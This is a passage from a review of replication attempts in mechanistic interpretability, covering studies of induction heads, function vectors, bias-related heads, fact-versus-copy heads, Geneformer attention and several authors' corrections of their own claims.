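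The 2022 evidence on small models without MLP blocks still stands, since Yin and Steinhardt did not test such models. Induction heads remain the more important of the two head types for the token-loss difference in models above 345 million parameters. It is still unproven that they account for most of that difference in large models, and the narrowing gap between the two types makes this less likely.

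Induction heads may also play a role during training that ablating a finished model cannot detect. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads at eight checkpoints in each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, but few-shot accuracy had already begun to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They did not test this directly by removing induction heads during training.

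### Function vectors in 36 models

Todd and colleagues built function vectors in five models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried the method on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 tasks with 50 test questions each. They compared each model's accuracy with an added vector and no examples to its accuracy with five examples. The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

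| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

A task vector is a simpler alternative that copies the whole residual stream at one layer from a prompt with examples, so it requires no choice of heads. The "best settings" row comes from a search over the layer, the number of heads and the strength of the vector, which covers 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 settings in a model with 32 layers. Da Silva and colleagues report the best score for each combination, so luck inflates the scores in this row.

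The default settings were less favourable than the original ones. They allowed at most 16 heads in models up to 14 billion parameters and 64 in larger ones, whereas Todd and colleagues used 20, 50 and 100 heads for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The 90% standard is also strict, because the original vectors recovered only 57.5% in GPT-J and 83.8% in the largest Llama when the prompt had no examples, so the low success rate at that level does not contradict the original results. However, nearly a quarter of combinations failed to reach even 50% with the best settings, which contradicts the claim that the method works in language models generally.

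The number of heads needed also varied, and a handful was enough for only some tasks and models. For capitals in Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Tasks such as opposites, past tenses and translation into English usually worked best with few heads, while translation from English needed 64 to 128.

These experiments are consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's ablations. A model may need certain heads to learn from examples, yet fail at the task when it receives only the sum of those heads' average outputs at a single layer.

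### Heads that write the answer and heads that cancel it

A list of influential heads can also combine heads with opposite effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, examined this in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, followed by a pair for the model to label. One family of rules used comparisons, such as labelling a pair A when its sum was more than 7, and the other depended on whether the sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

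Wang first shortlisted 20 to 30 heads for each combination of model and task. The shortlist included heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples, and heads with the largest direct contributions in either direction. Wang then compared prompts with the same question but different rules to test whether each head's direct contribution pushed the model towards the right label or away from it. Across the six combinations, Wang counted 54 "writers", which supported the right label, and 27 "cancellers", which opposed it. The same head can count more than once if it appears in both tasks.

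The next table shows the effects of zero-ablating each group on 500 new prompts. The first three columns of results give the change in the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

| Rules, model | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without either | Accuracy, intact model | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
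| Comparison, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Comparison, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Divisibility, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Divisibility, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

In the first row, removing all 14 heads together had no net effect, which alone would suggest that they do not matter, but separating the groups shows that they do.

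Ranking heads by the size of their effect, ignoring its sign, gave inconsistent results. Summed over the three models, the 20 heads with the largest effects under mean ablation included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers for the comparison rules. For divisibility, they included 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers. Todd and colleagues ranked heads by signed effects, which would tend to put cancellers at the bottom of the list. Mixing writers with cancellers is therefore a problem for scores that ignore the sign, and these results do not show that the original function vectors contained cancellers. Wang did not compare the two ways of selecting heads.

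The gains in accuracy are weaker evidence than the changes in log-probability. If all rules and pairs of numbers are equally common, always giving the label for pairs that do not satisfy the rule would be right about 61% of the time for comparisons and 71% for divisibility. The intact models did worse than this, so an ablation could raise accuracy simply by making the model give the more common label more often. Mean-ablating the writers also raised accuracy on divisibility in all three models (from 54.6% to 63.4% in the 1-billion-parameter model, for example), although it lowered the average preference for the right label. This problem is less likely to affect the assignment of roles, because that depends on what changes when only the rule changes.

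The roles held when Wang applied the groups from one family of rules to the other, but not always for ordinary words. In Pythia-410M, the cancellers from the comparison task helped the model name opposites, since removing them lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56. For capitals, the same group still worked against the right answer. "Canceller" thus describes what a head does in a particular task.

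### Screening the remaining heads in Qwen

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) also reports heads that oppose the answer. The paper studies prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" after compliments and "bar" after complaints. Its main model is Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 1,152 heads. According to the paper, about 20 heads store the type of each sentence at the label that follows it. About 90 "reader" heads later find labels whose sentence type matches the new sentence and copy them, and about two dozen "brake" heads oppose whichever label came last.

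The readers resemble induction heads that match types of sentence instead of exact words. This supports a version of the 2022 account for tasks in which the answer appears in the prompt, but it does not show that the standard induction score identifies the right heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the 16 heads with the highest induction scores increased the model's preference for the right label by about 1 in log-probability.

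Gao and Gao started with 67 named heads. To find any they had missed, they mean-ablated heads one at a time at the last token of the prompt. They measured the change in the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

| Screen | Labels | Heads in these layers | Heads added | Named heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 20 to 27 | Arbitrary | 256 | 8 | 75 |
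| Layers 0 to 19 | Arbitrary | 640 | 4 | 79 |
| Layers 16 to 35 | Meaningful words | 640 | 110 | 189 |

The screen of layers 20 to 27 largely confirmed the original list, which already included the four heads with the largest effects. Removing any one of eight heads not on the list lowered the margin by more than 0.03, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. These layers contain 223 unlisted heads, so about six intervals would fall entirely below zero by chance, though not necessarily with effects that large. Four of the eight were further readers. Gao and Gao removed the other four together on new prompts, which lowered the margin by 0.12 to 0.25, while removing random heads from the same layers did not lower it.

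In layers 0 to 19, 636 of the 640 heads changed the margin by less than 0.02, and only one lowered it by more than 0.03. The influential early heads that Gao and Gao inspected attended mainly to parts of the prompt other than the labels, contrary to their expectation. They still added four of these heads, but the combined effect of the remaining early heads was almost unchanged.

Changing the labels affected the list much more than testing more heads did. When the labels were words that described the sentences, such as "animal" and "food", another 110 heads mattered. Of these, 37 were in layers 28 to 35. Earlier tests with arbitrary labels had suggested that no heads were missing from those layers, and Gao and Gao had expected at most ten. The list of heads nearly tripled, but most of the new heads did the same kinds of job as the named ones, so the description of the algorithm still held.

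Gao and Gao tested the lists by keeping only the named heads intact at the last token and replacing every other head's output there with its output from another prompt.

| Heads kept at the last token | Margin, "foo" and "bar" | Margin, "zorp" and "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random heads, about as many as the 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |

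The 79 heads keep 49% and 59% of the margin, far more than random heads do. Gao and Gao call the set of 189 complete because it does at least as well as the full model. But it favours the right label more than twice as strongly as the full model does, mainly because it excludes heads in the later layers that tend to reduce support for the answer. A circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour would have to include their effect. The test also leaves every earlier token untouched, so it cannot show whether the list includes all the heads that store information at the labels.

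In Llama-3.2-3B, heads with small individual effects had large effects as a group. None of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 changed the margin by more than 0.12 on its own. Gao and Gao then tested groups of heads on new prompts. Removing the 24 heads with the strongest braking effects raised the margin by 1.90, while removing random heads raised it by 0.12. Removing the top 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.56, while removing random heads did not change it.

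An earlier version of the test of the 79 heads gave the opposite result. With "foo" and "bar", the margin appeared to be 0.49 above the full model's, but the corrected figure is 0.28 below it. The replacement outputs had come from the next prompt in the dataset, which contained the same sentences with a different pair of arbitrary labels, so they still carried useful information about the answer. With meaningful labels, the next prompt had the two labels swapped, so the replacements favoured the wrong answer and made the circuit look worse. Gao and Gao disclose the error and now take replacements only from prompts with the same pair of labels. The correction also reversed a result for SmolLM3-3B, another model they tested, and raised the scores of the circuits in both SmolLM3 and Llama.

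## Failed replications of named heads and authors' own corrections

Function-vector heads remained important for few-shot learning when researchers tested more models, but an independent researcher had much less success replicating the finding that certain heads are a cause of social bias.

### Heads said to cause bias

In 2026, Han and colleagues proposed a method called DiffHeads for finding and removing the attention heads that make a chat model's answers unfair. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, tried to reproduce their findings on two models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Alam's version selects the heads in four steps:

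1. Ask the model to choose between two social groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. Ask once for a direct answer and once with the instruction to think step by step.
2. Label an answer unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to.
3. Score every head by how strongly it writes along a reference direction while the model produces its answer, with separate scores for unfair and fair answers.
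4. Select the heads in the top 20 for unfair answers but not in the top 20 for fair ones.

This gave ten heads in each model. The claims about heads did not replicate, though the behaviour itself replicated well. Qwen's direct answers were unfair 80.0% of the time, compared with 22.5% after step-by-step reasoning, and Llama's figures were 77.8% and 16.7%.

The original work placed the bias-related heads mainly in late layers. Alam checked this in two models, using two versions of the reference direction and two labelling rules, and found no late concentration in any of the eight combinations. In seven, the heads lay earlier than chance would predict, but in Qwen this shift was significant with only one version of the reference direction. The results therefore contradict the late-layer claim for these models but do not establish that the heads are concentrated in early layers.

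Alam then set the selected heads to zero on 80 new questions. The percentages in the table leave out answers that were neither clearly fair nor clearly unfair.

| Model, layer used for the reference direction | Unfair, intact model | Unfair, heads ablated | Unclassifiable answers after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 0 |
| Qwen, same layer as the head | 76.2% | 87.3% | 1 |
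| Llama, same layer as the head | 70.8% | 79.5% | 7 |
| Llama, final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% | 25 |

Measured unfairness fell in the last row, but nearly a third of the answers had become unclassifiable. Alam attributes the drop to damaged output and excludes the result under a 20% limit on unclassifiable answers, which applied to every set of heads. None of the remaining sets reduced unfairness.

Alam also ablated ten random sets of heads per model, matched by layer to one of the selected sets. Unfairness rates ranged from 64.1% to 100% across the nine usable random sets in Qwen, and from 60.3% to 88.6% across the eight usable ones in Llama. Comparing against a single random set, as is usual in this line of work, could therefore make the same ten heads look harmful, helpful or irrelevant, depending on the random set.

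A failure to find an effect is informative only if the experiment could have found one. As a positive control, Alam repeated the procedure with the two labels swapped, and ablating the resulting heads had a clear effect in both models. Alam also discarded two early runs in which the ablation code had stopped working without raising an error, because such runs look the same as runs in which ablation truly has no effect.

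### What the bias score measures

Alam first attributed the scores to answer length, since picking a group takes few words and declining takes many. To test this, Alam scored the heads again by contrasting long answers with short ones, ignoring fairness. Across all heads, these scores correlated with the fairness scores at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Several further checks also supported the length explanation, but all were correlational.

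Alam then asked the original 60 questions with two more instructions, one asking for a detailed explanation and the other for a single short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, both of which had been rare. The next table gives the correlation of the ten selected heads' score with answer length and with the unfair label for each kind of prompt.

| Prompt | Answers | Correlation with length | Correlation with unfair label |
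|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step by step | 40 | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | 60 | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | +0.725 |

The score cannot be measuring length, because its correlation with length ranged from strongly negative to positive within individual prompts. Pooling all four prompts gave a correlation of −0.758, which had again seemed to confirm the length explanation. The one-sentence answers averaged only ten tokens and varied little in length, which alone would weaken a correlation with length. Stronger evidence is that the score still tracked the label when the answers were almost equally long.

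This does not establish that the heads carry bias, because they may respond to the name of a group instead of to unfairness. Of the 60 one-sentence answers, 59 were either unfair and named a group or fair and named none, so these data cannot separate the two explanations. The kind of prompt explained 64% of the variance in the score, more than length (43%) or the label (27%).

Unlike the original study, Alam's used 60 questions rather than 2,516 to select heads, ran the models with weights compressed to 4 bits, and labelled the answers with fixed rules rather than a language model. The rules matched Alam's own blind labels on 86.7% of 120 answers. Alam also had to guess some details, such as the reference direction, because the original description doesn't specify them. Alam accepts that the small sample could have hidden an effect, but this is less likely because the scores were highly consistent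 between halves of the data. The result is strong evidence against this way of identifying bias heads in these two models, but it doesn't show that no heads contribute to bias.

### Heads that weigh stored facts against the prompt

Other named heads have passed a re-test, but the explanation of what they do has failed. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from its weights.

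In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers of the IOI circuit, stood out for favouring the stored fact. The heads that most strongly favoured copying included all three name movers. Ablating 10.7 and 11.10 together lowered the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Both heads attend mainly to the false word and lower its logit, so multiplying their attention to that word should raise the share. Multiplying it by five raised the share to about 50%.

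*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this account and two related ones, by Yu and colleagues and by McDougall and colleagues. The main experiment replicated. On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the factual answer 412 times normally and 5,032 times with the attention multiplied by five. Multiplying by ten gave 5,274, so the original best setting was slightly off. Boosting random heads from the same layers did not have this effect. The effect also held when Campregher and colleagues rewrote the prompts with three sentence structures in all nine combinations.

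These heads suppress copying in general, not just false statements as Ortu and colleagues proposed. When the prompt stated the true fact instead, boosting the heads made GPT-2 less likely to repeat it. With the heads boosted by a factor of ten, it gave the right answer less than 70% of the time. McDougall and colleagues had already argued that head 10.7 suppresses copying in general. The heads still matter, but they are not specific to false statements.

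The prompts had also made recall look stronger than it was. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject contained the right answer, as in "Honda Aviator" for a question about the manufacturer. With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the factual answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the fact nor the false word.

A head's effect could also reverse with the subject matter. In Pythia-6.9B, head 24.5 favoured the copied word when the answer was a place and the stored fact when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a sweep that reported only averages would have missed it.

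### A second reproduction of the same claim

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the same work separately, although the two teams came from the same university and shared an author. They found that, with no false statement before the prompt, GPT-2 correctly completed only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts and Pythia only 9,137 of its own, although Ortu and colleagues had described each model as completing all of them correctly. Dotsinski's team rebuilt the datasets and still found the main results in both models. Boosting the two GPT-2 heads raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%.

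The results were weaker when Dotsinski and colleagues extended the work to Llama 3.1 8B, where only one head strongly favoured the copied word. Switching it off, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the factual share only from 15% to 22%. They could not tell whether the mechanism is spread over more heads in this model or their method of measuring each head's contribution fails there. The result limits how far the original claim generalises but does not contradict it for GPT-2.

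The choice of prompts mattered as much as the heads. More than half of the GPT-2 dataset was about vehicles and computers, where product names often include the maker. Boosting the two heads made factual answers outnumber copied ones in only three of the dataset's subject categories. Replacing the repeated sentence with the question "What company developed iPhone?" raised the share of factual answers to 49.8% without changing any head. The original prompts repeat the sentence word for word, which encourages copying and partly explains why the heads that suppress copying seemed so decisive.

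### Top-ranked heads in a model of gene activity

Researchers also name heads in transformers that do not process language. Geneformer, for example, is trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, and biologists have read its attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links. Kendiukhov then ablated the top heads and tested how well the model predicts which genes change when one gene is suppressed. The score is the chance that an affected gene ranks above an unaffected one, so guessing gives 0.5.

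| Heads ablated | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

The drop for random heads was significant (p < 10⁻⁸), but none of the drops for top-ranked heads was. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. The interventions did take effect, since ablating top-ranked heads changed the model's outputs 23 times as much as ablating the same number of random heads.

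The comparison with random heads may be an artefact of the layer where the score was read. The intact model's score of 0.704 matches the one Kendiukhov calculated from attention in layer 13. If the ablation tests used the same readout, changes in later layers could not have affected it. This would explain why ablating every head in layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged. The match with known regulatory links was strongest in late layers, so many top-ranked heads may lie too late to influence the readout, while random heads are spread over the whole model. The drop of 0.007 is also small, and Alam's results show how much random sets can differ.

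Two results that do not depend on the ablations also count against the regulatory reading. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies between cells scored 0.881, far better than attention did. Adding attention to such simple measurements did not improve predictions.

### Necessary heads that do not transfer

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined heads that pass the usual ablation tests and asked how much this reveals about their role. The study covered Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Quirke separates four kinds of evidence:

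- Necessity: ablating the head damages one kind of question more than the others.
- Decodability: a probe can read the requested computation from the head's output.
- Repair: restoring the head's own output undoes the damage on the same prompt.
- Transfer: copying the head's output into another prompt makes the model carry out the first prompt's computation there.

The best example is Qwen's performance on questions about adding and subtracting times. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, but by at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. For the leading head, 0.0, restoring its output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. The head therefore seems to signal which operation to perform.

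Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. In a control where both prompts required the same computation, the rise was 1.338, so the head was carrying general information about the prompt rather than the choice between addition and subtraction.

Eight of the nine heads or groups of heads in Quirke's main results passed the repair test over the prompt, but none of those eight passed the transfer test. The ninth mattered mainly while the model was producing its answer, so the transfer test did not apply to it. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type.

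The transfer test may also miss real effects. In one control, Quirke added a function vector to a prompt that left the task open, and success rose from 26.7% to 80.0%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified a different task, as in the head experiments. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, the method could override the requested operation in one of three training runs. The signal in the other two runs was too weak to test.

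These results don't undermine the ablation findings, but they weaken claims that a head "selects addition" or "detects dates" when the only support is that the behaviour depends on the head and a probe can decode the information there. Claims about Todd and colleagues' function vectors have stronger support because the vectors did transfer a task to new prompts.

### From three users to fifty

Some authors correct their own findings when they extend their work. Huang's larger rerun, for example, weakened the evidence that five heads were specific to copying. Deng (2026) reports another correction in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, from a study that gave Qwen3-4B a memory of individual users. For each simulated user, Deng trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on that user's history. Deng then searched four attention matrices in each of 36 layers for those that training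 had changed most.

A pilot with three users supported three claims. With 50 users, they fared as follows:

| Claim from three users | Result with 50 users |
|---|---|
| The output matrix in layer 30 is among the three most changed | Retracted: it ranked 31st of 144 |
| MLP weights change little compared with attention | Not measured again, so still provisional |
| The changes concentrate in a band of middle and late layers | Confirmed |

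Deng writes that two of the three claims were not fully confirmed, but only one was contradicted. The pilot's two highest-ranked matrices, the query matrices in layers 35 and 22, kept first and second place. The confirmed claim is the broadest of the three. Similarly, the factual-recall re-tests supported a region better than an exact layer.

These rankings measure how much the weights changed, not whether the changes matter. Deng tested whether they matter by removing the adapter's changes to the query matrices in layers 21 to 35 for all 50 users. The model became better at recognising that a fact was absent from a user's history (from 40.3% to 73.3%) and worse at recalling facts that were present (from 42.0% to 22.3%). Removing the query changes in layers 5 to 19 moved neither figure by more than three points. Removing the changes to the value matrices in layers 21 to 35 had more than half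 the effect of removing the query changes there, so the effect is specific to those layers but only partly to the query matrices.

### An advantage that depended on the control

The second version of *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) corrects an error that a larger sample would not have exposed. The paper is about which layers are best for finding a concept, such as formality, in a model's activations. At each layer, Henry calculates a direction from the average activation on texts that express the concept to the average on texts that do not. This direction turns considerably over some stretches of layers before settling, and Henry calls the layer just after each stretch a handoff layer. A concept has an average of 2.2 handoff layers per model.

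Version 1, from May 2026, reported that ablating the direction at handoff layers reduced the separation between the two kinds of text more than ablating it at a control layer of similar depth. The difference was 32.5 percentage points, which Henry took as evidence that the settling of the direction matters. But the comparison ablated all of a concept's handoff layers and only one control layer, which was matched in depth to the shallowest handoff layer.

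Version 2, from August, uses one control layer for each handoff layer:

| Comparison | Average advantage of handoff layers |
|---|---|
| Version 1, unequal numbers of layers | +32.5 points |
| Version 1's design repeated on the larger set of models | +41.9 points |
| Equal numbers, 25 models without known measurement problems | +3.6 points |
| Equal numbers, all 29 models | −5.7 points |

Repeating the flawed comparison on more models increased the advantage of handoff layers. With the better control, handoff layers did better in 263 of 493 combinations of model and concept, which is about chance. The average is negative partly because two GPT-2 models have extreme values of −73 and −145 points. The +3.6 also depends on which models are included, since another defensible choice of 25 models gives −5.6. The correction therefore reverses the claim that handoff layers are special.

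Henry's other main results held. Removing a concept's direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. In 69% of combinations, about the same as before, probes taken after the direction had settled did better than probes taken at the layer with the greatest separation. But the new control shows that this advantage comes from using later layers in general.

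More data did help overturn a different claim in the same paper. Version 1 reported that models with one type of attention favoured the handoff layer far more often than models with another (11 of 13 against 2 of 7). In version 2, the counts were 13 of 17 and 6 of 9, and the difference was no longer significant. Henry notes that the added models account for only part of the change.

### The missing count

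Corrections like these cannot be used to estimate the field's failure rate, because authors choose whether to disclose an error and researchers choose which claims to re-test. Suppose 200 of 1,000 published claims are wrong, a true failure rate of 20%. If re-tests of half the wrong claims and a tenth of the right ones are published, the literature will contain 100 failures and 80 successes, a failure rate of 56%. If only one wrong claim in 20 is publicly shown to be wrong, it will contain 10 failures and 80 successes, a rate of 11%.

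The number of withdrawn claims is also a poor measure of reliability. Henry withdraws 16 claims, while Deng retracts one. Some of Henry's 16 appeared only in interim drafts, and some concern interpretations or descriptions of the method, not components. The longer list may reflect a more thorough review, and a paper with no list may have had no review.

There appears to be no systematic count of how many claims about named components researchers have tried to replicate, or how many held up. The closest surveys measure other things:

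- *Position* (2026) examines whether ten interpretability papers, including Wang and colleagues' work on IOI, disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims.
- *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. Language models did most of the coding. Of 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction.
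- *The Story is Not the Science* evaluates work by AI research agents, including replications, by running their code again.

Even repeated runs are hard to count as successes or failures in the third survey. Many failures came from missing software or activations of the wrong shape, which are not evidence about whether the scientific claim is true. In one replication, on how a model predicts acronyms, repeated runs found overlapping circuits, but one measure of the circuit's performance was 0.72 instead of 0.66. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the claim was about the components or the score.

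To count failed replications usefully, researchers would have to choose the claims before anyone knew the re-test results, and define success separately for a component's identity, location, sign, existence and specificity. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point out that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments. They describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct, but that their methods differed too much to compare directly.
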